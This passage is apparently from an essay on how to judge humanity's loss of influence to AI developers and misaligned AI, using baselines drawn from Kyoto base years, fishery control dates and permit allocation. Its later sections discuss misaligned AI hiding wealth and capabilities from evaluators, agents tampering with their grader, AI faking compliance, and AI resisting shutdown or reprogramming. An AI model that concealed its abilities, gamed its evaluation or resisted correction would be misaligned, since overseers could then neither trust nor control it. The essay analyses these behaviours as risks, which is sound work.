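| 1 | 9.85% | 16.34% | 12.22% | 12.47% |
| 2 | 10.50% | 17.70% | 12.88% | 14.11% |
| 4 | 10.87% | 18.51% | 13.29% | 15.44% |

In the first row, wealth has no effect on who controls AI, so only the expectation of faster growth affects rates. Competition for control raises one-year rates from about 3% to between 10% and 16%. Most of the increase occurs between *λ* = 0 and *λ* = 1, so the result does not depend on a winner-take-all world.

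Households start out saving about 80% of everything the economy produces. Without competition, they would instead live off their capital for the first 5 to 12 years because they expect to be much richer later. Maresca accepts that 80% is extreme and that real frictions would reduce it. He compares this to a prisoner's dilemma. Every household saves more to get ahead of the others, none succeeds, and all would be better off if they could agree to save less.

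Maresca gives every household the same wealth and beliefs to keep the mathematics manageable, so nobody in the model gets ahead. That makes it a poor guide to who would win a real race. A family that spends all its income on rent and food can't save 80% of it, so a real race would probably leave the rich with a larger share on the day of arrival than they had when the race began.

### Does the race achieve anything?

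In the paper's model, AI creates wealth by raising productivity at a fixed rate, and household saving affects neither the amount of AI labour nor the date transformative AI arrives. A reader who commented on Maresca's online summary of the paper objected that savings pay for data centres, which bring transformative AI closer. Heavy saving might then benefit everyone by making people rich sooner, and "prisoner's dilemma" would be the wrong name for it.

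Maresca called this a reasonable criticism and said both effects were probably at work. He pointed to Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, who expected companies to build more than they needed because everyone was going to race. He added that the paper was mainly about interest rates and contained no strong claims about welfare.

The objection weakens the claim that the saving is wasted, but it makes a deployment baseline look worse. If competing for a larger share at deployment also brings deployment forward, there is less time to learn how to align the AI. Whether earlier deployment is good then depends on how likely the AI is to be aligned, and the model leaves out the risk of misalignment.

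Bond markets show little sign of Maresca's effect so far. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025, revised July 2026), Andrews and Farboodi looked at US government bonds around 30 releases of major AI models. Long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mostly around releases after which Metaculus users expected general AI sooner. In Maresca's model, such news should raise yields.

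AI news can lower yields for other reasons, so this is not a clean test. For example, the gains from AI may go to wealthy households that save a lot and buy safe assets, or investors may decide that faster growth makes government debt safer. In a later model by Maresca, the safe interest rate falls to near zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11% (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, 2026). Workers in that model who cannot buy risky assets save desperately to protect their purchasing power, according to *AI could send interest rates higher*, from the newsletter The Breakdown. The newsletter also quotes Maresca as saying that his two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities". If the same expectations can move rates in either direction, we can't tell from interest rates alone whether people have begun to race.

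### Emissions measured from 1990

The Kyoto Protocol, adopted in 1997, also needed a reference date. Under it, most industrialised countries accepted limits on their greenhouse gas emissions for 2008 to 2012, each set as a percentage of the country's emissions in a base year. Higher emissions in the base year meant a higher limit, so choosing a year that was still in the future would have given governments a reason to delay cuts.

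For most countries the base year was 1990, seven years in the past. Practical considerations favoured it too. Negotiators considered averaging 1988 to 1992 but rejected this partly because emissions data from before 1990 were incomplete. When Japan tried to introduce 1995, the chairman was reluctant to reopen one of the few points countries had agreed on early.

Some countries wanted to measure a group of industrial gases containing fluorine from 1995 instead of 1990. Norway refused because it had already cut its emissions of these gases between those years, so the later date would have given it a smaller allowance. The negotiators let each country choose either year. According to the list kept by the UNFCCC, the United Nations climate convention, Norway chose 1990 and most others chose 1995.

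Norway's complaint also applies to AI developers. A company that delays a model for safety reasons may gain less influence in the meantime than its rivals. If the reference date falls after the delay, the company's baseline is lower because it was careful.

The protocol also let countries moving from communism to a market economy ask for a different base year. Bulgaria and Poland used 1988, Romania 1989, Slovenia 1986 and Hungary the years 1985 to 1987. Heavy industry in the region shrank drastically after communism ended, so emissions fell far below base-year levels for reasons that had little to do with climate policy. EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2012)626* (2012) projected that emissions from the 12 countries that had joined the European Union since 2004 would be about 37.9% below base-year levels during the Kyoto period.

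Ten of these countries had Kyoto targets, and they had promised cuts of only 6% or 8%. On the UNFCCC's base-year figures, that left them with about 460 million tonnes of spare allowances a year, nearly a third of their base-year emissions. Russia and Ukraine also had surpluses, since their targets let them emit as much as in 1990.

The Kyoto Protocol based Poland's emissions allowance on its emissions in 1988, years before the treaty existed, so nobody there had kept a steelworks running that year to earn a larger allowance. The past date prevented a race to raise emissions, as it should have. But so much had changed between the base year and the treaty that it also gave governments allowances they had done little to earn and did not need. An early baseline for influence could do the same for a region whose share was about to shrink anyway. Under Kyoto, the date also became something to bargain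 over once some countries could pick their own base year.

Poland, Romania and Slovenia kept the same base years for the Kyoto Protocol's second period, according to the UNFCCC's list, so none of them could have raised its baseline by emitting more in the meantime.

### Fishing for a record

American fisheries regulators deal with the incentive more directly. In many fisheries, boats compete for fish until their combined catch reaches the season's limit. If regulators plan to replace this system with a fixed share for each boat, they often base the shares on past catches. Owners who hear of the plan have a reason to fish harder or send in more boats to build a record.

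To discourage this, regulators announce a control date and warn that catches after it may not count. The National Marine Fisheries Service's *Control Date for Qualifying Landings History in the Central Gulf of Alaska* (2012), published on 26 December, set the date at 31 December 2012 for trawlers that catch fish such as pollock. The agency explained that publishing it so close to the date would avoid prompting speculation beforehand and would not disadvantage anyone who fished after the date unaware of it. The fishing year also ended on 31 December, so a full year's catch could count.

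For the western part of the Gulf, the National Marine Fisheries Service (2013) went a little further and announced a control date of 1 March later that month, when it had already passed. The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *description of control dates for pfmc fisheries* (2024) includes a similar case, in which the council picked 23 June 2014 on the basis of discussions at its meeting that month. It wanted to discourage speculative fishing for swordfish and thresher sharks while it reviewed the rules. In each case owners had a few days' warning at most, although they might have guessed that a date was coming. (Some would say that owners are responsible only for what they did once they knew.)

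These notices are good evidence that experienced regulators expect people to rush to act before a future date. They don't show how large the rush would have been without a control date, or how much of it a control date prevents.

Regulators may also depart from a control date. The notice for the central Gulf of Alaska imposes no legal obligation, and it leaves the regional council free to choose another date or to limit permits that owners acquired before it. The National Marine Fisheries Service's *Fisheries of the Caribbean, Gulf of Mexico, and South Atlantic* (2001) announced a revised control date for charter boats in the Gulf of Mexico. An owner who expects the date to move may go on building a catch record. If enough owners do so and then demand credit for their catches, regulators will be more tempted to move the date. A past date therefore removes the incentive to race only if people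 believe it won't be replaced with a later one.

A past reference date is easier to apply to fishing than to influence because fish can be counted. The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Control date*, which concerns vessels that entered certain fisheries after 13 September 2006, advises owners that they may need to keep records proving their participation. Nobody keeps comparable records of influence, so a past reference date would start arguments about how much influence each party had held.

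### Permits that follow output

Emissions trading offers the clearest comparison between a fixed baseline and a rolling one. Companies need a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and regulators often give them some permits free. Regulators can base the number of free permits on a company's output in a fixed past year, or update it to follow recent output.

Suppose a cement works emits one tonne of carbon dioxide for each tonne of cement, and a permit costs $50. With a fixed allocation, one more tonne of cement costs the works $50, since it has to buy another permit or use one it could have sold. If the regulator gives out 0.8 free permits for each tonne of last year's output, the extra tonne still costs $50 now but brings in permits worth $40 next year. Ignoring a year's interest, the permit cost of the extra tonne falls to $10, so the works has a reason to make more cement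 than it would with a fixed allocation.

Under a fixed limit on total emissions, companies can't all emit more. If they all try, they bid up the price of permits instead, much as Maresca's households drive up interest rates without getting ahead of one another.

Updating does have an advantage over a fixed allocation, under which a cement plant that has shut down may keep receiving permits for cement it no longer makes, while a new plant gets nothing. A regulator who wants to help new companies, or to stop production from moving abroad, may choose updating even though it leads to some extra output. The rolling baseline for influence has a similar trade-off, since it makes room for newcomers but rewards anyone who grabs more influence.

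### Nobody issues shares of influence

A fisheries agency can enforce a control date because it hands out the fishing rights. If it decides not to credit a boat's catch after that date, the extra catch earns the owner no extra share. The Kyoto Protocol had weaker enforcement, and Canada announced in 2011 that it would withdraw, but governments at least agreed on a list of allowances and a system for counting them.

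No institution hands out influence over the long-run future. If philosophers declared 2020 the reference date, a company that had gained influence since then would keep it, and a misaligned AI system would have no reason to return anything. Announcing a future date would probably not start much of a race either, because people would not expect to gain anything from the rule. The fisheries and emissions cases therefore apply to AI only if somebody can enforce the date, such as a government that licenses AI developers or taxes their gains.

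In Maresca's model, wealth brings control of AI whether or not anyone thinks it should, so the race to save starts without an enforcer. A past date could stop this race only if someone changed how control is allocated. If AI labour were allocated by households' 2020 wealth, for instance, nobody could get more of it by saving now. The strategic premium would disappear, and one-year interest rates in the model would return to about 3%.

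In Maresca's model, dividing AI labour equally among households would have the same effect as dividing it by past wealth, because the households start equally rich. In the real world, an equal division would give the poorest half of adults half of all AI labour, while a division by past wealth would give them about 2%. Both would remove the reason to race, so preventing the race doesn't favour past shares over equal ones.

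## Influence already ceded to AI developers

AI developers are human, so when influence passes to them from the public, humanity's total stays the same. In the three-group example, developers rise from 1% of all influence at the early date to 18% at deployment and 30% now, and their share of human-held influence grows from a hundredth to a third. If misaligned AI had gained nothing in the meantime, humanity would still hold 100%, and a critic who looked only at the total would have nothing to object to.

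The early baseline counts 29 of the developers' 30 points as excess, the deployment baseline 12, and the rolling baseline only half a point. None of these rules depends on how developers gained their influence, so a point gained by selling a useful product counts the same as one gained by deceiving a regulator.

Whether humanity's total is the right thing to watch depends on how far developers want what everyone else wants. Let *c* be the value to the public of a unit of influence in developers' hands, as a fraction of its value in the public's own hands. Suppose that influence held by misaligned AI is worth nothing to the public. All the influence in the world is then worth

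(public's share) + *c* × (developers' share)

to the public.

| | Early date | Deployment | Now |
|---|---|---|---|
| *c* = 1 | 100 | 98 | 90 |
| *c* = 0.5 | 99.5 | 89 | 75 |
| *c* = 0 | 99 | 80 | 60 |

Only humanity's total influence matters if *c* is 1, but if *c* is 0, losing influence to developers is as bad for the public as losing it to a paperclip maximizer.

The division also affects how well the public can protect itself. Taylor's theorem applies to any coalition, so the public can use it against developers and misaligned AI together if it has AI as good as theirs. The public's floor is 80% if it still holds the 80% it had at deployment, but only 50% if it holds 60%, and it has no useful floor once it holds less than half.

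### Six routes to influence

The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a way to judge people's holdings without choosing a date. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he argued that people are entitled to whatever reached them through a series of legitimate steps, however much that is.

- **Acquisition:** people may come to own things that nobody owned before, as long as this doesn't leave others worse off.
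- **Transfer:** people may receive what its owner chooses to sell or give them, but not what they get by theft or fraud.
- **Rectification:** if someone has broken either of the other principles, holdings should move towards what they would have been otherwise.

Influence reaches AI developers by at least six routes, and Nozick's principles fit some of them much better than others.

| Route | What developers gain | Verdict on Nozick's principles |
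|---|---|---|
| Sale | Customers' money | Just, if customers choose freely and nobody deceives them |
| Investment | Capital | Just, on the same conditions |
| Employment | Work and inventions | Just, if staff agree to the terms |
| Use of products | Trust, habits and data | Unclear, because trust is not property |
| Political access | A say in laws and public spending | Unjust, if officials give away power they do not own |
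| Unlicensed use of others' work | Training material | Unjust, if the authors had a right to refuse |

Investment partly moves people into the group of developers, which includes the owners of AI companies. A saver whose pension fund buys shares in one becomes, in a small way, a developer. The developers' share of influence rises, although she may be richer than before. But she will probably have little say in what the company does, so most of the influence goes to the people who run it.

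Employers' need for workers has also limited what they can do. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. Anyone who wants to do something on that scale has to persuade many people that it is at least acceptable, but a company that replaces its staff with AI no longer does. Its workers lose the power to block a project by refusing to work. Nozick could find no fault with this, since an employer may stop hiring and the workers never owned that power, but it is still a loss of influence.

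Products can shift influence without anyone deciding to transfer it. 80,000 Hours worries that people will come to depend on AI advisers that slightly favour the companies that built them. If a company trains this bias in and hides it, that is close to fraud. But careless training could also produce the bias, and the company would then gain just as much influence without deceiving anyone.

Political access is a problem because an official's power belongs to the public. In an invented scenario from 80,000 Hours, a company, Apex AI, gets three of the nine seats on a council that directs all American AI development, and also supplies the council's AI advisers. Even if every official agreed freely, they gave away something that was not theirs. Nozick's own remedy was a minimal state, which would have few favours worth buying, but a state that weak might struggle to restrain a company with millions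 of AI workers.

For unlicensed work, the principle of rectification requires a guess about what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a company now worth $100 billion trained its models on a million books without permission. If the authors would have sold licences for $1,000 each, the company owes them $1 billion and keeps 99% of its value. If they would have refused, and the company could not have built its models without them, it might owe them most of what it has. (Such claims may also weaken with time, as Jeremy Waldron argued about historical injustices that later circumstances supersede.)

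### A million tickets

Sales look like the easiest route to defend, and Nozick's best-known example is about them. A million people each pay 25 cents to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, who ends up with $250,000, far more than anyone else. Nozick asked what anyone could complain about, since those who paid were entitled to their 25 cents and chose to spend it this way, and people who stayed at home still have everything they had before.

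G. A. Cohen replied in 1977 that the people who stayed at home may well have a complaint, because great wealth brings power over others. What a person can do with her holdings depends partly on how much other people hold. This is especially clear with influence. Suppose ten shareholders each own 10% of a company and decide everything by majority vote. One of them buys out five others and now owns 60%. The remaining four still own 10% each, but they can no longer affect any vote.

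The buyers themselves may also regret the result. Suppose 100 million people can each buy an AI assistant worth $50 a year more to them than it costs. Each sale adds to the developer's power, which does $100 of harm spread evenly over all 100 million people. A buyer gains $50 and bears a ten-thousandth of a cent of the harm from her own purchase, so she buys. If everyone buys, each bears $100 of harm and ends up $50 worse off. Many of the small delegations to AI that people fear will lead to gradual disempowerment have this structure.

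Each buyer's consent to her own purchase is a good reason to let the developer keep her money, but a much weaker reason to accept the power that comes from all the sales together. Almost all the harm from each purchase falls on other people, who neither agreed to that purchase nor could have prevented it. A follower of Nozick might answer that the buyers are free to organise a boycott, but each of them would do better still if the others boycotted and she did not.

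Nozick accepted one limit on the combined effect of legitimate purchases. Nobody may acquire all the drinkable water in a desert and charge what they like for it, even if they bought it legitimately, one well at a time. His baseline is counterfactual, since the test is whether other people are worse off than they would have been if nobody had appropriated the water. AI developers could pass this test by making everyone richer, even if the public were left with almost no say over the future.

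### The same owner with different aims

A developer can also keep all its influence but end up using it for different purposes. Hubinger gives the example of an AI that faithfully obeys Google's chief executive. Suppose that, on his measure of optimization power, this AI scores 20 bits at making money for Google, as good as the best of about a million random plans, but only 5 bits at leaving the world in a good state, as good as the best of 32. The chief executive wants both, but he may put most of his resources into making money because the AI does that well, or because rivals with similar systems leave him little choice.

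If a person splits his resources equally between making money and his other values, and the money-making half doubles every year while the other half grows by 20%, only about 7% of his resources will serve his other values after five years. No one else has taken any of his resources, and all three baselines would still count his share as entirely human. Christiano prefers to ask which values control resources rather than which people do, and that would reveal the change.

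Mohseni has a related result about an AI that cares about a measurable stand-in for human welfare. Write *ψ* for how faithfully the stand-in tracks welfare, from 0 to 1. An AI with alignment *α* then bargains as if its alignment were only

*αψ* / (1 − *α* + *αψ*).

An AI with an *α* of 0.9 behaves like one with an *α* of 0.82 if *ψ* is 0.5, and like one with an *α* of 0.47 if *ψ* is 0.1. The formula can also apply to companies. If AI remains a tool, Mohseni writes, the other party in his model is the people who control it, and *α* is how much they care about everyone else. A company that sincerely wants to help the public but judges its success by how many hours people spend with its products may do much less good than it intends.

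### Who controls what AI cannot do without

The earlier results from Mohseni's bargaining model treat humanity as a single party, but his Proposition 8 divides it into groups. If AI can buy something it needs from any of several identical groups, each group gets only its disagreement payoff, however badly the AI needs it.

Suppose an AI cannot run without electricity, and any of ten similar towns could supply all it needs. Because the AI doesn't depend on any particular town, if one asks for a good price, another will offer a lower one. The towns will keep undercutting one another until the winner gets no more than it would have had without a deal. They could avoid this by selling jointly, because the AI would then have no other supplier.

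Some people propose governing AI by controlling chokepoints such as chips and data centres. Mohseni agrees that this preserves human leverage over AI, but the leverage belongs to whoever controls the chokepoints. In an example he computed, a small elite controls what the AI depends on. Until the AI is nearly independent, the elite stays better off than it was before AI, even if the AI doesn't care about people at all. Everyone else needs the AI to care a great deal to stay better off, and they need this long before that point. The example also gives everyone else less bargaining power and more to lose if talks fail, so the gap does not come from the chokepoint alone.

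Humanity's total share can make it look as if people bargained well even when most of them are worse off. Suppose humans need 10% of all resources to be as well off as before AI, and they get 20%, but a small group keeps 15 of those 20 percentage points. Everyone else is left with 5%, about half of what they need.

This makes developers' influence hard to classify as a loss or a protection. If developers control the chips, their leverage may stop misaligned AI from taking more influence. Whether the public benefits then depends on how developers treat the public, which Mohseni calls "the alignment question, asked of people."

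### What falling pay shows

Influence already seems to be moving away from ordinary people, judging by recent American figures. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. Official annual figures in FRED's *Shares of gross domestic income* fit this trend, falling from 53.0% in 2021 to 50.9% in 2025. The newspaper adds that 2026 is on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929, which is not quite right because FRED gives 49.5% for 1929 itself.

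The choice of date matters here too. Workers' share is almost 9 percentage points below its 1970 peak of 58.4%, but only 1.3 points below its 2025 level. About 6 of the 9 points had gone by 2014, long before current AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026) shows a different official measure also at a record low. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports that Barr, of the Federal Reserve, dates the start of the fall to 2001. Economists disagree about how much of the long decline comes from weaker bargaining power, automation or changes in how businesses record their income, according to International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026).

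Small year-to-year changes are also hard to trust. At the end of 2025, the official figure for 2024 was 51.9%, but by September 2026 statisticians had revised it to 51.4%. That revision is as large as the fall from 2024 to 2025, so a critic using a rolling baseline could easily mistake one for the other.

The figures are even less informative about AI developers. In DBnomics' *Table 1.11. Percentage Shares of Gross Domestic Income*, the half of income that does not go to employees includes the profits of every industry, along with items such as depreciation. If employees' share falls by a percentage point, that point may go to oil companies or banks. An AI researcher's salary counts as employee pay, so a developer that hired thousands of highly paid researchers could raise employees' share.

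A smaller labor share also doesn't mean lower pay. If the economy's income had grown by 2.6%, total pay would be the same at 49.6% of income as at 50.9%. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports that real income grew at an annual rate of 4.4% in that quarter. Developers' own income is a better measure of their economic weight. According to 80,000 Hours, no company earns as much as 1% of world output, so by this measure developers are far from the 30% in the three-group example. Income may understate the influence of a company that keeps its best models to itself, though nobody knows by how much.

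### Payment for value created

A defender of AI developers could say that the developers created much of their own influence. Suppose the public started with 99 units of influence and developers with 1. If the total grew to 165, the public could keep all 99 units and still fall to a 60% share, with developers holding 49.5 units and misaligned AI 16.5. On this account, the public's share falls by 39 points without any transfer, and restoring the early shares would require taking away influence that only developers ever had. Customers also gain from each sale, or they would not buy.

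This is a good argument against treating all 29 points as stolen, but a less persuasive reason for developers to keep them permanently, because the value a company adds is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. The leading American developers are so close together, by Amodei's account, that if one had never existed, customers would probably have had something similar a few months later. Nozick used the same reasoning to argue that a patent should last about as long as it would have taken someone else to make the discovery independently. For a leading AI model, that might be less than a year.

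Another defence is that concentrated control may be safer. 80,000 Hours presents this argument, although it considers extreme concentration of power one of the world's most pressing problems. A developer without competitors would be under less pressure to neglect safety. Fewer people would have access to AI that could help them make biological weapons, and if one country held all the power, there could be no war between great powers.

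The value of *c* determines how good a bargain this is for the public. Suppose that putting one developer in charge of all powerful AI would cut misaligned AI's share from 10% to 2%, but would raise developers' share from 30% to 58% and reduce the public's from 60% to 40%. Humanity's total rises by 8 points. The public is better off only if

40 + 58*c* > 60 + 30*c*,

which requires *c* to be above about 0.71. So influence in the developer's hands would have to be worth at least 71% as much to the public as influence in its own.

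People disagree about whether *c* could be that high. Autocrats repress people partly to stay in power, so a ruler whose power was completely secure would have less reason to. But someone willing to seize that much power might well have other bad traits, and nobody could make them keep their promises. No ruler has ever been so secure, so history is a poor guide. 80,000 Hours doubts that the trade is necessary, since regulation and international agreements could reduce the same dangers. It also warns that a contest for sole control could make developers more reckless. Some precautions involve no trade. For example, auditing an AI system's actual goals makes it harder for either a company or a misaligned AI to tamper with them.

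A developer might offer to take control only until the danger has passed and then give the influence back. Such a promise is as hard to believe as one from an AI that is about to become more powerful. The public should therefore make it enforceable while developers still need things the public can refuse, such as permission to build data centres.

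## Influence held by misaligned AI systems

In the three-group example, misaligned AI systems now hold 10% of all influence. All ten points count as humanity's loss under the early baseline, compared with eight under the deployment baseline and half a point under the rolling baseline. The deployment baseline excludes the systems' first two points, although they presumably gained those in the same way as the rest. The baselines differ less here than they did for AI developers, but each point may matter more. Influence held by developers is probably still worth something to the public, whereas in the example, influence held by misaligned AI is worth nothing.

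### Keeping 90% and getting back 10%

Strategy-stealing can protect the 90% of influence that humans still hold, but it can't recover the other 10%. If people copy the way the misaligned systems invest, both sides' resources grow at the same rate, and the ratio stays at nine to one. Similarly, the investor in the Ponzi scheme that *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* describes never gets the money back. Anyone who sets the baseline at an early date, when humans held 100%, therefore needs a separate argument that people can recover what they lost.

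Taylor's theorem sets a floor and no ceiling, so it leaves room for such an argument. A majority has options that a minority cannot copy, and Christiano's reply was that people who control most resources could use them to stop the misaligned systems. (Investors in a real Ponzi scheme sometimes get part of their money back for a similar reason, since a court can order whoever holds it to return it.)

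However, stopping the systems might mean a fight. Suppose people and AI systems now hold 100 units in total, of which people have 90. If people are certain to win but the fight destroys a fraction *d* of the total, they end up with 100 × (1 − *d*) units, so they gain only if it destroys less than a tenth. A critic who looked only at shares would miss this loss, because people's share would rise to 100% even if the fight destroyed most of the total.

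The risk of defeat is a bigger obstacle. If people would lose everything in a defeat, even a fight that destroys nothing is worth 100 units times their chance of winning. They already have 90 units, so fighting is better only if that chance exceeds 90%. If the systems held 2%, the chance of winning would have to exceed 98%. Weaker systems would be easier to beat, but people would also have less to win back.

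This reasoning assumes that strategy-stealing works and people can keep their 90 units without fighting, which makes the case for using force fairly weak. The case is strongest where strategy-stealing fails. If people cannot match the systems' strategies and expect to fall to 40 units, even a fifty-fifty fight is better than waiting.

### When only one side saves

Misaligned AI can also increase its share of influence without taking anything from anyone. Christiano called this a one-time advantage for systems that care more about the long-run future than people do.

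Suppose an AI controls 1% of resources and devotes all of it to the long run. Humans control the other 99% but spend 90% of that on present needs and pleasures, leaving 9.9% of all resources for the long run. The AI then has 1/10.9, or about 9%, of long-run influence, and would have less if people set aside more.

| Part of their resources that humans devote to the long run | AI's share of long-run influence |
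|---|---|
| All | 1% |
| Half | 2% |
| A tenth | 9% |
| A hundredth | 50% |

The long-run share of influence held by misaligned systems also depends on their starting share. If they started with 10% of influence and people still devoted only a tenth of their resources to the long run, the systems would end up with about 53% of long-run influence. Humans would be a minority, and Taylor's theorem does not protect a minority's influence.

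If the reference date is before this shift, humanity's baseline is 99% and it has lost about eight points; if the date is after, the baseline is about 91% and humanity has lost nothing. It is also hard to say when the shift happens. One could argue that the AI had 9% from the start, because people were never going to use most of their money for the long run. But people can still change their minds about money they haven't spent, so their influence is still flexible. That is a reason to count the full 99% as theirs until they spend it.

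The eight points are a real loss only if people would come to regret their choice. Wei Dai found Christiano's treatment "too glib" because people might wish on reflection that they had put far more weight on the long run. If they would have no such regret, they are more like the farmer who sold some land to pay for a holiday and enjoyed it.

Dai also doubted that the advantage would occur only once. It would occur only once if people let their 9.9 units grow as fast as the AI's. But if everyone earns 10% a year, and people keep spending half their earnings while the AI reinvests everything, the AI has about 51% of the total after 50 years.

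Christiano suggested that a majority might recover the advantage by taxing savers. Reducing the AI's share from 9% to 1% would take a flat tax of about 89% on everyone's long-run savings, and the government would have to put all the revenue into long-run funds for people. If it spent the revenue on present needs, the tax would shrink the AI's savings and people's savings by the same proportion, and the AI would still have 9%.

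### Holdings nobody has found

A government can tax only the savings it can find, and a misaligned system's influence might be similarly hard to find. The system might keep money in accounts under people's names, run copies of itself on rented computers, or have abilities that its developers never noticed.

Suppose people believe that misaligned AI held 2% of influence at deployment, but it secretly held another 6%. They think their own share was 98%, when it was really 92%. Under a deployment baseline, they have no claim to the hidden 6% when they discover it, because the AI already held it on the reference date. Under a rolling baseline, the discovery will look like a sudden loss of six points in a year when nothing changed hands, unless someone corrects the previous year's figures. The starting figure for an early baseline is much safer, because AI systems held no influence before any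 were capable of it, and nobody has to search old accounts to confirm that. People still have to find out how much the systems hold now.

A defender of the deployment baseline could protect only the holdings that AI systems had declared by the reference date. A system would then have a reason to disclose its holdings, unless it expected people to seize them or shut it down as soon as it did.

Mohseni's Proposition 6 describes a similar incentive to hide ability. It assumes that people would halt an AI they recognised as highly capable, and that such systems are not too common. Under these assumptions, all highly capable systems will hide their abilities if they lose less by hiding than they can expect to gain by continuing to run. For example, if continuing is worth 100 to a system and it loses 20 by hiding, it does better to hide unless evaluators have at least an 80% chance of catching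 it. The same holds for an aligned system that values continuing, so hiding would not be evidence of misalignment. Mohseni recommends against basing the decision to halt on capability alone.

AI systems that hide their abilities are a particular problem if the deployment date is defined as when a model reaches a certain level of ability. If a model reaches that level in March but hides this until December, the official date comes nine months late, and any influence it gains in those months counts as part of its starting share.

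Harsher penalties can make deception more attractive to AI systems. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) model families of AI systems that compete for resources and spread by natural selection. People restrict systems they judge to be selfish, but their judgments are imperfect. Genuine compliance spreads only if the penalties are strong enough to discourage selfish behaviour but not so strong that faking compliance or evading control works better. As an example of the danger, they cite a 2026 capability evaluation at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 AI agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them.

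Lo and Zhao also find that alignment which depends on restrictions can erode once the restrictions end. This creates another difficulty in fixing a date. Suppose an AI system that is aligned at deployment manages 5% of the world's resources for its users, and those resources count towards humanity's 98%. If the system's successors gradually stop serving their users, the 5% passes to misaligned AI without any transaction that an auditor could date.

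Developers cannot yet confidently rule out misalignment in their own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but lists as a limitation that those capabilities might be stronger than the company believes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the report's argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

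Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing. They assessed the risk of catastrophe, and their conclusions give no reason to suspect that any current model has secret wealth. Still, people can't be sure how much influence misaligned systems hold if they can't be sure which systems are misaligned. Limited capability will also become less reassuring as models improve.

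### Whether an AI system can own its share

So far, any influence that misaligned AI holds has counted as influence it ought not to have. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue for a more permissive rule, under which AGI systems could make contracts, hold property and sue for harm, as corporations can. Their reason is human safety, and the argument does not depend on whether AI systems are conscious.

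Under current law, an AI system belongs to the company that built it. If its goals differ somewhat from the company's, the company has good reason to shut it down or reprogram it, and the system has reason to resist because either would stop it from achieving its goals. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does.

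| | Without trade | With trade |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay peaceful | 3 each | 6 each |
| One attacks | Attacker 4, victim 0 | Attacker 4, victim 0 |
| Both attack | 1 each | 1 each |

Without trade, a side facing a peaceful opponent gets 4 if it attacks and 3 if it stays peaceful. Facing an aggressive opponent, it gets 1 if it attacks and 0 if it stays peaceful. Both sides therefore attack and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if neither attacked. Enforceable contracts allow the two sides to trade. For example, people might give an AI computing power in exchange for a cancer cure, and then make many more such deals. If this trade is worth 3 to each side, each gets 6 when both stay peaceful, while attacking a peaceful opponent still brings only 4. But a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, so each has to trust the other to some extent.

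Salib and Goldstein doubt that a simple right not to be shut down would work, because people could not credibly promise to keep honouring it as AI improved, and because it would help AI systems only at people's expense. They also think a contract in which people and AI systems promised not to destroy each other would be useless, because after a breach nobody would be left to sue.

The argument depends on people having something to sell. In the table, peace stops being worthwhile for the AI once trade is worth less than 1 to it. Mohseni objects that the gains from trade disappear as AI stops depending on people, and that contract and property rights then give an AI no reason to stay peaceful. Salib and Goldstein expect human work to remain worth buying for longer than many people think, even if AI becomes better at every task. But they set aside the most capable systems, which "may simply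 not need anything from humans". So their proposal seems more useful for the transition than for the long run.

AI property rights are hard to combine with an early baseline that sets humanity's share of influence at 100%. If AI systems earn 5% of all influence by selling cures to willing buyers, humanity falls five points short of that standard. Someone who accepts AI property rights must either stop counting voluntary sales as losses or give up the 100% standard. A government that tried to reverse every AI gain would also destroy the benefits of trade and give AI systems a reason to attack again. However, this argument does not require letting AI systems keep what they have already stolen, because their incentive to trade comes from what they can earn in future.

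Other proposals differ on whether people could take an AI's property away. *Against Coercion (2026)* proposes that an AI should have legal personhood and inalienable ownership of its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and of the computing power it needs to exist. The paper leaves open how the law should count copies of an AI. If each one counted as a separate person, an AI could multiply its entitlement a thousandfold by making a thousand copies. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch (2026)* argues that existing law could give AI systems rights and still allow people to switch them off, as long as courts balance the competing rights and follow due process. If so, an AI could hold a share legitimately and still lose it after a fair hearing. That arrangement is easier to defend while nobody can reliably tell which systems are misaligned.

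Some people also make a moral case for letting AI systems hold influence. They argue that humans losing influence relative to AI need not be bad if it happens peacefully, because AI systems with goals of their own may deserve a part in the future, as human children do. They compare people who resist this with 18th-century aristocrats who could have tried to stop the industrial revolution to keep their relative power. Many aristocrats grew richer from industry, and over time they came to value the welfare of other classes more.

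Christiano has been more cautious about this cosmopolitan attitude. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* quotes his observation that many people have a strong intuition that we should be happy for our AI descendants. He did not share this intuition, because he thought it came from comparing AI systems to children, when comparing them to corporations would be just as accurate. The essay itself criticizes pessimists for relying too much on the stereotype of the paperclip maximizer. An essay from Forethought favours handing decisions to AI systems that think carefully about what is best to do, even if their conclusions differ greatly from current practice, but its author is also very worried that amoral, profit-maximizing AI could take control of most of the world's resources.

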